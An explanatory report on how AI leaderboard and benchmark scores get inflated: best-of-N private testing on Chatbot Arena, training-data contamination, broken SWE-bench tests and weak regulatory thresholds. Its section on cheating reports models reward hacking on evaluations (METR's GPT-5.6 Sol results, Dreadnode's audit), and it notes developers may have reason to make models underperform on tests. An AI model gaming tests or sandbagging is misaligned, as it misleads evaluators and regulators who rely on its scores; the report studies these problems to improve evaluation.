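Suppose a developer tests several equally good variants and publishes only the best score. Each score is off by 10 points and is equally likely to be too high or too low. With one variant, the average error is zero. With two, the published score is too low only if both scores are too low, which happens one time in four. The average error of the published score is therefore 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10, or +5 points, even though every vote was honest.

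The same reasoning applies in general. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that one variant's score is at most *x*. The best of *N* independent scores is at most *x* only if all of them are, which has probability *F*(*x*)^*N*. This is smaller than *F*(*x*) wherever *F*(*x*) lies between 0 and 1. The best score is therefore more likely than a single score to exceed any such *x*, and it is higher on average.

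The size of the effect depends on the number of variants and the random error in their scores. If errors are normally distributed with a standard error of 10 points, which corresponds to about 1,200 votes, a single variant has a 2% chance of scoring at least 20 points too high. The chance that at least one variant does is 21% with 10 variants and 46% with 27. On average, the best score is too high by 15 points with 10 variants and by 20 points with 27.

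Real variants also differ in how much voters like them. If true skill and luck each have a standard deviation of 10 points, the observed scores have a standard deviation of about 14 (the square root of 10² + 10²). The best observed score is then further above the average than if all variants were equally skilled, but only half of its lead over the average is error, because skill and luck contribute equally to the differences between scores.

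| Variants tested | Equal skill: gain, all luck | Varying skill: total gain | Real part | Illusory part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 15 | 22 | 11 | 11 |
| 27 | 20 | 28 | 14 | 14 |

With 27 variants, the developer finds one that is about 14 points better than its average variant, but publishes a score that makes it look 28 points better. Users benefit from the real 14-point gain only if the company releases the winning variant, which Meta did not do with Maverick.

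### A hundred points, fifty or eleven

The preprint of *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives two estimates of the gain from private testing. A summary of findings gives about 100 points for 10 variants, the figure The Decoder reported, while the main text and an appendix give about 50 points for 20 variants. The two estimates cannot describe the same simulation, because testing more variants cannot lower the expected maximum score. The abstract of the later version, for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, contains neither figure and no longer names the companies. It says only that "one provider" tested 27 variants.

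The 50-point gain is easier to believe than the 100-point gain. To gain 100 points from 10 variants, a developer would need scores with a standard deviation of about 65 points, which is a lot for versions of one model. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires a standard deviation of about 27.

LMArena replied that the effect is around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and that it disappears as new votes come in. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, criticises the audit's simulation for drawing scores from a normal distribution whose spread the researchers simply chose. The current preprint describes a simulation of individual battles instead, but the result still depends on how different the variants are, which the researchers did not measure for any company's real variants.

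LMArena simulated identical variants, so its 11 points come entirely from luck. With normally distributed errors, the exact expected value in this case is 14 points. Singh and colleagues get 18 in their appendix because they use an approximation that is too high for small numbers of variants. The two sides' estimates of the effect of luck alone therefore differ by only a few points.

The rest of the gap between 11 and 50 points comes from real differences between variants. If each of the 20 simulated variants had received 3,000 votes, luck would account for only about 3 of the 50 points. LMArena argues that the gain from real differences is not a distortion, because one purpose of a benchmark is to help developers find their best model.

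This is a good argument if the question is which released model voters prefer. A company that tried 27 variants and released the best one has a better-liked model, and a visitor has no reason to care how it was chosen. The argument is weaker if people use the ranking to judge which company is better at building models. In one of Singh and colleagues' simulations, the developer with the weaker set of variants overtakes a stronger rival because the rival submits only one.

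### Two tests on the live site

In March 2025, Singh and colleagues submitted their own models to Arena to see what happens in practice. They first entered the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names, without telling the operator. One copy scored 1052, with a margin of error of 21 to 22 points, and the other scored 1069, with a margin of 19 to 23. Four other models ranked between the two copies.

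LMArena answered that the difference is ordinary noise because the intervals overlap (it gave the lower score as 1054). The explanation is correct. If the margins are 95% intervals, as is usual, two identical models would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. But the researchers had presented the gap as a benefit of submitting twice, and that benefit comes from noise. A company that published only the higher score, 1069, would move up four places without improving its model.

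The second test used two different variants of Aya-Vision-32B, both candidates for release. One scored 1059, with a margin of 18 to 23 points, and the other scored 1097, with a margin of 25 to 29. Nine models ranked between them. These intervals also overlap slightly, but that alone does not show the difference was random. By the same calculation, chance would produce a gap of 38 points or more only about 3% of the time, so voters probably did prefer the higher-scoring variant. A 38-point lead would mean winning 55% of decided votes, though the true lead may well be smaller.

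Each test used one pair of models, so the experiments can't provide a reliable average. They do show that leaderboard scores were close enough for modest differences to change a model's rank.

### Training on Arena's prompts

Private testing also gives a developer more prompts to train on. Singh and colleagues tested how much this helps by training three copies of a small Cohere model that differed only in the share of Arena data in their training material. They then used GPT-4o to compare each copy's answers with those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts selected from Arena.

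| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112%, while scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, fell slightly. The researchers conclude from this that the improvement is specific to Arena.

LMArena objected that ArenaHard is not the Arena, because it has a fixed set of prompts and no human voters. Singh and colleagues had justified using it by citing a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard results and the rankings from Arena votes. But that correlation comes from models in general and, as Goodhart's law warns, may not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena material. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reported 112% gain, a rise in win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, would be worth about 200 points. Nobody has shown a gain of that size with human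 voters, so LMArena's objection to the 112% figure is justified.

The experiment still suggests that Arena data probably gives developers some advantage. Some of the questions visitors ask are repeats. In a sample of almost 200,000 conversations from Cohere's records, about 20% of the prompts were exact or near duplicates of others. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. A company that has one month's prompts has therefore already seen some of the next month's questions.

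It is harder to decide whether such training counts as gaming. The MMLU result is weak evidence, because a model could become much better at answering ordinary users' questions without learning more academic facts. Experts could provide better evidence by checking whether the answers had become more accurate or only more appealing. The experiment also involved only one small model, and although it shows what a company could do with the data, it doesn't show that any company has done so.

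### What fresh votes correct

LMArena's main defence is that new visitors keep voting after a model's release, so any luck in its score fades. This is true, but it can take many votes. Suppose a model starts with 3,000 votes from private testing and a lucky excess of 11 points. If Arena pools the old and new votes, 2,000 fresh votes reduce the excess only to about 7 points, because three fifths of the votes still come from private testing. Reducing it to one point would take about 30,000 fresh votes. Ranking the model on fresh votes alone would remove the excess at once, but the score would have a larger random error at first.

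The timing matters because a launch gets most of its publicity in the first few days. In its reply, LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 votes after its release. By the calculation above, LMArena would remove the label while more than half of the luck remained in the score.

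Fresh votes make the score a more precise measure of voters' preferences, but they don't correct for tuning to those preferences. If a company selects the variant with the longest and most cheerful answers because visitors like them, new visitors will like them too, and the score will stay high.

The Decoder quotes LMArena as saying that if testing helps models adapt to the preferences of millions of people, "that's a positive thing". That may be right for a company choosing a model for casual conversation, but someone who needs correct legal or medical information is poorly served by votes from visitors who cannot check the answers. The Decoder also reports that Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, became "a bit suspicious" when a Gemini model led the ranking by a wide margin but did worse in his own use. One user's experience proves little, but tuning models to voters' preferences would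 cause this sort of mismatch.

Arena corrects for part of this. Its leaderboard has adjusted for style, such as length and formatting, by default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026), which describes a separate voting experiment built on Arena's method. The adjustment estimates how many votes a model gains from these features and removes that advantage from its score. It can't remove the effect of qualities it doesn't measure, such as flattery, and developers can look for those next.

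### The rules a year later

Singh and colleagues made five demands of Arena: that it permanently publish every submitted variant's score, set a public limit on private variants (for example, three at a time), retire proprietary and open models in equal proportion, choose battles to reduce uncertainty, and list all retired models. Arena's policy as of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), meets one of these demands in full.

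| Demand | Policy of April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish all scores, with no retraction | Not adopted. Arena gives private results only to the developer, who can withdraw a variant during testing. |
| Limit the number of private variants | Not adopted. Developers may test multiple variants "subject to our system's constraints". |
| Retire models equally across licence types | Not adopted. Arena may retire a model if a newer version exists, or if several developers offer better and cheaper ones. |
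| Sample battles to reduce uncertainty | Partly adopted at most. Selection is "typically uniform", with more battles for new and leading models. |
| List all retired models | Adopted. A public list exists. |

Under LMArena's September 2025 policy, a model was more likely to be sampled if its score was high or uncertain (LMArena, 2025). The second condition was close to what Singh and colleagues had asked for. The 2026 version drops that condition as a general rule, although new models, whose scores are the least certain, still get extra battles. The list of retired models dates from 15 June 2025, according to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, an older version of the rules.

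Arena also made changes that address the Maverick case more than the audit. A developer can now publish a score for a model up to two weeks before its general release, but must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it has tested the public version. A developer cannot stop tests of a public model once they begin. Scores from private testing remain "preliminary" until the model has enough fresh votes, but Arena no longer specifies in its policy how many votes are enough.

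Together these rules make it much harder to advertise one model and release another. But they do little to fix the best-of-*N* problem, because the scores of withdrawn variants stay private. A reader who sees a score of 1400 can't tell whether the developer tested one variant or thirty.

Yang and Chen (2026) show how much this missing number matters in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* They calculate how many hidden variants a developer would need to have tested for chance to plausibly explain a published lead. The answer depends on how alike the variants are. On a fixed benchmark, similar variants get mostly the same items right, so extra attempts gain less. In their examples, 27 related variants require the same correction as between 5 and 19 independent ones. On Arena, different visitors judge each variant, so the chance errors in the scores are largely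 independent even when the variants are identical, as the Aya-Vision-8B test showed.

Yang and Chen also examined 394 leads between models ranked next to each other on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks open models by fixed benchmarks. In 391 cases the lead was too small to be statistically convincing, even if no developer had selected among variants. Private testing therefore matters most for the few leads that would otherwise be clear, since readers should not have trusted the order in the other cases anyway.

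### Income from the companies it ranks

Arena began as a university research project and is now a business. SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026) reports that two University of California, Berkeley researchers founded it in 2023 and that it raised $100 million in May 2025, soon after the audit appeared, and another $150 million in January 2026. Its customers include OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft (Roof and Drew, *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*), all of which develop models that Arena can rank.

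The company sells evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. It launched its first commercial product in September 2025 and said that sales had reached an annual rate of more than $30 million by December (Pulse 2.0, *LMArena*). Sacra, an outside research firm, estimates that the rate had risen to $100 million by June 2026 (Asplund, *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*).

Arena responds to doubts about its neutrality by saying that its business depends on being neutral. According to TBPN Digest's *LM Arena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation to become the neutral benchmark* (2026), its co-founder Anastasios Angelopoulos presented independence from the laboratories as the company's main strength in a January 2026 interview, and argued that tens of millions of real votes make overfitting difficult. Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model* adds that only anonymous votes count towards the ranking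 and that the paid product uses the same votes. If customers suspected that rivals could buy a better place, the product would lose its value for all of them.

That is a strong reason for Arena not to sell places on the leaderboard, and there is no public evidence that a payment has ever changed a score. It is a weaker safeguard when the paying companies want the same thing, as developers that test many variants do: they would all prefer to keep their failures private, and Arena could lose business if it stopped them. But Arena allowed this before it had a commercial product, so the income cannot explain why the policy was introduced, though it might make the policy hard to change.

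## Contamination and overfitting: what measurements show

Unlike Chatbot Arena, fixed benchmarks have answers that can leak into a model's training data, and a model trained on them can score well by reproducing them. Such contamination makes the score a poor guide to how the model will do on new problems, and it can happen without the developer's knowledge. Researchers have measured its effect in several ways, with estimates ranging from almost nothing to 15 points or more, depending on the model and the benchmark.

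### How test material gets into training data

Developers train language models on enormous amounts of web text, and public benchmarks are on the web. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the main ways benchmark material gets into training data. A crawler may collect the benchmark's own files, or blog posts, teaching materials and worked solutions that discuss its items. Later in training, developers tune the model on collections of questions and answers, some of which resemble benchmark items. Some practitioners also add test items on purpose to raise their score.

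Careful developers delete documents from their training data that share long runs of words with a test item. This filter misses paraphrases and translations. In one problem from GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic, James regularly sends letters to two friends, and the solver must calculate how many pages he writes in a year. A web page with the same problem rewritten to be about Maria and her postcards would pass the filter, although the calculation is identical.

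Synthetic data raises a similar difficulty. Developers often have one model write practice problems for another. If they show the first model benchmark items as examples, the practice set will closely resemble the test without containing any of its items.

A developer can also overfit to a test without training on anything related to it, by repeatedly choosing the model version that scores best. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) points out that a whole field can do this in good faith. Researchers keep the techniques that improve results on a popular benchmark, and over the years those techniques come to suit that benchmark in particular.

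### Signs of contamination

Outsiders rarely get to see a training set, so they look for signs of contamination in a model's answers.

The most direct way to check for contamination is to write new items of the same kind and difficulty as the benchmark's and compare a model's scores on the two sets. A lower score on the new items suggests memorisation, but it could also mean that the new items are harder. Equal scores don't prove that the training data was free of benchmark items, because a strong model may do equally well on items it has seen and items it hasn't.

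Researchers can test for contamination without writing new items by comparing a model's scores on items published before and after its training data ends. LiveCodeBench, which Ganhotra discusses, sorts programming problems by date to allow this comparison. But recent problems may be harder than old ones, and a developer may have updated the model since its stated cutoff date. Ganhotra also cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan, which compared performance on the programming problems most and least similar to a model's training data and found gaps of 32% to 62.5%. Some of that gap may have a cause other than contamination, since common problems tend to be both easier and more widely discussed online.

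A third method tests whether the model can recall exact items. Researchers may measure whether the test's wording is unusually predictable to the model, ask it to complete a question from the first half, or ask it to supply a hidden answer option. All of these can produce false alarms. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tried the hidden-option test on three leading models, using newly generated problems that they could not have seen. The models still guessed some options correctly, though far fewer than on older benchmarks, and the researchers suspect that a pattern in the problems made those options predictable. Recall tests also miss contamination, because a model can benefit from an item that it cannot recite.

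### GSM1k: a twin for an old test

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) at the data company Scale AI introduced GSM1k, the best-known fresh test, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They wanted to know whether high scores on GSM8K, which OpenAI published in 2021, reflected real skill.

Annotators saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that needed the same number of steps. They did not use language models, which might have reproduced memorised problems. Other annotators then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team dropped any problem on which the answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the checks. The team then discarded 170 of these so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8K, which left 1,205.

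The team also checked that the new problems were not harder than the old ones. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, annotators solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones. Two language models trained only on data from before GSM8K's publication did about equally well on both sets.

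The worst models scored 8% lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. That drop is too large for chance to explain, since the standard error of the difference is about 1.6 points for a model that solves 80% of both sets. Microsoft's Phi models and the French company Mistral's models showed a drop at almost every size. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's text also tended to drop more, but this accounted for only about a third of the variation.

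The leading models of the time, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, scored little or no lower on the new problems. Their developers may have filtered the training data better, or the models may have learned arithmetic well enough not to need memorised answers. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. Memorisation can also add less to a high score, since a model that solves 95% of new problems can gain at most 5 percentage points from it.

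Even the models with large drops had real skill. GSM8K overstated the ability of Phi-2, a small model, which scored 6% lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them.

### Larger drops in 2026

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a similar comparison for current programming models. It starts from DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks that Epoch AI describes as written from scratch to limit contamination. The MaxxBench benchmark changes the requirements or starting code of 89 of these tasks and adjusts the tests to match. A model that understands the tasks should cope with most of the changes.

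| Model | Original tasks | Modified tasks | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 |

Both drops are larger than any that Zhang and colleagues found among well-known models in 2024. The comparison is not exact, because changing a requirement can make a programming task harder, so some of the drop may be unrelated to familiarity. Kimi stayed ahead of the other model, but its lead shrank from 8 points to 5.5.

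The same researchers looked for more specific evidence in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks with hidden tests. They checked whether a model stated requirements that appear only in those tests. While solving 63 tasks, Kimi-K3.1-Pro did so on 9 and its predecessor Kimi-K3 on 1. In one example, the researchers asked Kimi-K3.1-Pro for the instructions to a task in four-part harmony, and it correctly listed the vocal ranges in the hidden test. A model could have learned such ranges from a music textbook, so some of these matches may be informed guesses. But Kimi-K3 presumably had access to similar textbooks. In an earlier audit by Schaeffer and Räuker, K3.1 also kept following hidden rules after the auditors had changed the task to contradict them, which is hard to explain as a guess.

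The strongest evidence comes from base models, which have been trained on general text but not yet tuned. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it answered. They counted an item as leaked only if the model wrote out another test question, with all its options and the reference answer, matching the original apart from capitals and spacing. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out more problems from HumanEval, a set of programming problems, in their original order, and reproduced a misspelling of "example".

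| Base model | HumanEval items recited | GSM8K items recited | Average on 20 benchmarks | Average with recited items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 5.1% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 4.4% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last when the researchers mark recited items wrong. That correction is too harsh as an estimate of skill, because a model may be able to solve a problem it has also memorised. On GSM8K, the correction cuts ERNIE's score from 91.2% to 17.2%. But ERNIE recited 80.1% of the problems, so it must have solved about 86% of the rest. If it had never seen the rest, contamination added about 5 points to its score, not the 74 that the correction removes. It had probably seen some of them, since the matching rule is strict, so the true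 figure could be higher. ERNIE's lead on the average of all 20 benchmarks was only about 5 points, so a much milder correction could also have removed it.

### Practising for a type of task

Some developers train on thousands of problems similar to a benchmark's test items, but not on the items themselves. They can argue that this is ordinary preparation, since a model, like a pupil, gets better at school arithmetic by practising it.

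*How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) counts heavy training on a task type as a second source of overestimation, alongside contamination. How much this training distorts a score depends on what people use the score to predict. A tutoring company that needs correct arithmetic can rely on an arithmetic score. Someone who takes the same score as a sign of general reasoning may overestimate the model, because the developer has improved one narrow skill that used to correlate with others. Training on Arena prompts raises the same question about what the resulting score predicts.

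Fresh tests like GSM1k can detect memorised items, but they contain the same type of problem as the original benchmark, so a model that has practised that type will do well on both. To find out whether the skill carries over to other types of problem, a tester has to change the task.

### Two withdrawals by OpenAI

Besides contamination, SWE-bench Verified and its intended successor had tests that mark correct programs wrong. OpenAI withdrew support for both within five months.

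In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, choosing ones that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. Because a faulty test can make a model keep failing, these problems were more likely to be flawed than a random sample would have been. The audit found flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the full benchmark. If nobody could solve those 82 fairly and all the other problems were sound, the highest honest score would be about 84%, compared with the best published score of 80.9%.

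In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation detail, such as a function name, that the description did not mention. In another 18.8%, they checked for features the description had not requested. Contamination helps with these problems because a model that has memorized the original fix can reproduce what the description leaves out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning referred to release notes containing the missing detail.

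OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from three companies about each problem, for up to 15 turns. Each model reproduced the original fix or details of the problem description word for word in some cases. GPT-5 had access to the solutions and could have revealed them, so a second automated judge checked the strongest cases for such leaks. OpenAI published examples but no rate, and the audit does not show how many points the models had gained from contamination.

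Epoch AI has described the benchmark's error rate as relatively low, but its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Both judgments can be right, because if 16% of problems are faulty, a comparison between models scoring 30% and 50% is barely affected, while a comparison between models scoring 79% and 81% may depend entirely on the faulty problems.

OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks. OpenAI's tests had found some contamination there too, but less, and no model could recite a complete fix. But the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, starting before OpenAI's recommendation. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted the recommendation. An automated review had put the share at 27.4%, while experienced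 engineers put it at 34.1%.

Some of the broken tasks are too easy because their tests accept incomplete work. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. In about another 25%, the tests were too strict or the instructions were incomplete or misleading. A model that failed every task in this second group could score at most about 75%, but the best score was 80.3%. The leading model must therefore have passed some of them, perhaps by guessing or remembering what the tests required.

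OpenAI and Anthropic already knew of the problem when they published their scores. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 mentioned evidence of memorisation beside its SWE-Bench Pro score, and that a footnote to Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.7 said its checks had flagged some problems in three SWE-bench versions.

These benchmarks remained in use after both withdrawals. *TestJack* (October 2026) still calls SWE-bench Verified the de facto standard for programming agents. SWE-Bench Pro has a revised public version. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for the original tasks and for a hard subset of the revised ones, from which the benchmark's makers excluded ambiguous tasks.

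### Rankings hold up better than scores

Older research on image recognition is more reassuring. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled pictures that researchers had used for almost a decade. They collected new pictures from the same sources and repeated the original labelling procedure as closely as they could.

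Every model did worse on the new pictures, by 11% to 14% on ImageNet and 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10. Such a drop could come from overfitting to the old items, a difference in difficulty between the two sets, or chance. The test sets were large enough to rule out chance. The newest models lost the least, whereas overfitting should have made them lose the most, because researchers had tuned them through more rounds on the old test. On CIFAR-10, the best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a much simpler method fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. The order of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that their pictures were slightly harder, and could recover the original ImageNet scores almost exactly by using only the easiest of them.

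The data-science contest site Kaggle allows a cleaner test because it randomly splits each test set into two parts of equal difficulty. Participants see their scores on one part throughout the contest, and the other part decides the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues) examined 120 contests and found that overfitting typically reduced accuracy by less than 1%, even among the best entries. The few exceptions included a contest with only 90 public test items and another whose data came from just seven people.

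These results are good evidence that choosing models by test score does little harm when the test is large, but much weaker evidence about contamination. Kaggle's participants did not have the answers, and the image models were trained on separate images, whereas language models may have been trained on the test itself.

The ImageNet study also shows that an absolute threshold can mislead even when the ranking of models barely changes. Recht and colleagues found that a model's score on the new pictures was close to 1.11 times its old score, minus 20.2 points. If a rule required at least 75% on the old test, a model that just passed would score about 63% on the new pictures, even without any cheating. A buyer who only wants the best model would make almost the same choice with either test, but a regulator who took 75% to mean that a model recognises three quarters of such pictures would be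 wrong.

Contamination adds to this problem. If it raised every model's score by 10 points, the ranking would stay the same, but every model with a true score between 65% and 75% would pass a 75% threshold. If it raises some scores more than others, the ranking also becomes unreliable. The measurements point to uneven effects, ranging from nothing to 8% on GSM1k and from 1.3 to 16.6 points for the four base models under the strict correction. Rankings are therefore safer than thresholds only among models whose developers kept test material out of the training data to about the same degree.

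Even an uncontaminated score can overstate a model's ability. METR (2026), an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that maintainers of open-source projects would not accept many of the solutions that pass the tests in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. A model that scores 60% on the benchmark may therefore resolve fewer than 60% of real problems in such projects.

### Cheating that nobody checks for

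A developer can also benefit from reward hacking, in which the model cheats during the test, even if the developer didn't arrange it. The developer only has to count every passed task as a success and not read the records of how the model passed. Reading them costs money and can only lower the score, so a developer that competes on scores has little reason to do it.

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much can depend on this. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test included more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, and METR normally counts cheating as failure. R&D World gives the three results:

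| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures | about 11.3 hours |
| Discard | about 71 hours (interval from 13 to 11,400 hours) |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours |

The most generous rule gives a result about 24 times as high as the strictest. METR did not consider any of the three results a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may understate Sol's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Discarding the cheating attempts removes data on several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative. METR (2026) reported that Sol's detected cheating rate was the highest of any public model it had tested with its standard harness. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's post before publication, and they did not remove this finding.

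For *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) of the security company Dreadnode ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, audited every attempt, and found that cheating was common across developers. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so 37.1% of all passes involved cheating. One earlier audit of the same benchmark had found cheating in only 0.3% of records, and another in 3.4% of successful attempts. The ordinary instructions did not forbid the shortcuts that Kouremetis counted as cheating, so the models' behaviour is less surprising, but the scores are still inaccurate. A strict prohibition reduced the share of attempts with cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%.

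Cheating also distorts rankings, because some models cheat more than others. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain) reports a comparison by the code-editor company Cursor of results with and without access to known fixes. Without access, Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0% on SWE-Bench Pro, and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. On a multilingual version of SWE-bench, Opus 4.6 at its highest setting rose from 15th to 8th of 18 listed configurations when access was removed. Cursor benefits from doubts about public benchmarks because it promotes its own private one, but its own model lost the most on SWE-Bench Pro.

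### Private test sets

The obvious remedy for contamination is a private test set, whose items the tester withholds from developers and the public. *M-GATE* (2026), for example, describes a language benchmark with a public leaderboard and a private test. The benchmark's makers release only sample items that are not part of the test.

Test items are hard to keep secret with closed models, because testers have to send them to the developer's servers. Zhang and colleagues did this with GSM1k, assuming that companies do not usually train on such requests, and held back a few extra problems in case that assumption was wrong.

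Scores can also reveal information about hidden test items. If a participant changes one answer and the score rises, the new answer must be right. A participant can also learn from random guesses by using their scores to combine them. Suppose that a hidden test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and a participant submits 100 sets of random answers. Each set scores about 50%, and the luckiest about 54%. If the participant reverses every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, those sets would score above 50% too. A majority vote across all 100 sets would then score about 60%, even if the participant knows nothing about the subject.

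*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) showed that on standard leaderboards this error can grow with the square root of the number of submissions, so four times as many submissions can double it. A developer that runs every new version of its model on the same hidden test gets the same kind of feedback, even if it never tries to work out the answers.

Kaggle limits how often participants can submit and rounds the scores, but its main protection against overfitting to the public score is to base the final ranking on a second hidden part of the test data, as *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) explains. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes such overfitting in a contest to detect signs of the Higgs boson in physics data. One team led the public ranking after tuning its settings semi-automatically to the public score, then fell to eighth in the final ranking, which was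 still an excellent result among almost 2,000 participants. *MS MARCO* (2021) reports that the leading entry on a public ranking of search systems would be expected to come third or fourth on private queries, depending on the measure. There were only 45 private queries, so part of that fall may be chance.

Blum and Hardt proposed showing a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeating the old score. Participants then learn nothing from small lucky gains, and the leaderboard's error grows far more slowly with the number of submissions. The method is weaker on small tests, where *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) found a way to overfit severely despite it. This matters for AI models because tests of long tasks are expensive to write and often small. DeepSWE has 113 tasks, not many more than the 90 public items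 in one of the Kaggle contests where the public score proved unreliable.

Keeping a test secret also makes errors in it harder to find. OpenAI could identify the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro's public set because it could read them, but outsiders can't check a private set this way. Zhang and colleagues compromised by promising to publish GSM1k once the best open models had reached 95% on it, or in June 2025 at the latest. Outsiders can then check old results, but the tester has to pay for a new test each time one is published.

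## Where laws and safety policies rely on evaluation scores

A misleading score on a commercial leaderboard costs buyers money, while one used under a law could free a developer from a duty or let the developer release a model that should have had stronger safeguards. But few rules set a score that a model must reach or stay below. Most use how much computation went into training to decide which developers have extra duties, then require those developers to test their models and report the results.

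### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The European Commission's *Article 51*, a web page with the Act's text as of 27 July 2026, sets out two ways a model can be classified as having systemic risk.

The first route covers models with "high-impact capabilities", which regulators assess using technical tools "including indicators and benchmarks". The article doesn't specify a benchmark or a score. The Act defines these capabilities as ones that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models, so the standard is relative. A model can drop out of the class because its rivals improved, and if the leading developers inflate their scores, the threshold rises for everyone else.

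The only number in the article is a computation threshold. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). A provider can estimate this from its hardware and the length of the training run, without testing the model. The count also has weaknesses, since a developer can get a more capable model from the same training computation by using better data or by letting the model reason for longer when it answers.

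The law firm Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains that a provider over the limit can still argue that its model poses no systemic risk because of the model's particular characteristics. Low benchmark scores would be obvious evidence for that argument. So even a rule based on computation gives some developers a reason to make their models underperform on tests.

On the second route, the Commission designates a model after weighing the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of parameters, the training data, computation, the kinds of input and output, benchmarks and evaluations of capability, and the number of users. The European Commission's *Recital 111* calls for an overall assessment of these criteria, and the Commission has stated in guidance on AI agents that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. The annex gives no weights, so even a developer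 that tests honestly cannot predict the outcome, and lowering one benchmark score would not guarantee that a model escapes designation.

Article 55 applies once a model is classed as having systemic risk. Its text, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, requires providers to evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, and to test it adversarially by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, but sets no pass mark.

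The Commission could give scores a larger role without a full new law. Article 51 lets it change the thresholds and add benchmarks through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament and the member states can block.

### What the Code of Practice requires of a test

Most of the detail is in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which independent experts drafted. Signing is voluntary. Providers that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, though signing is not conclusive proof. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused.

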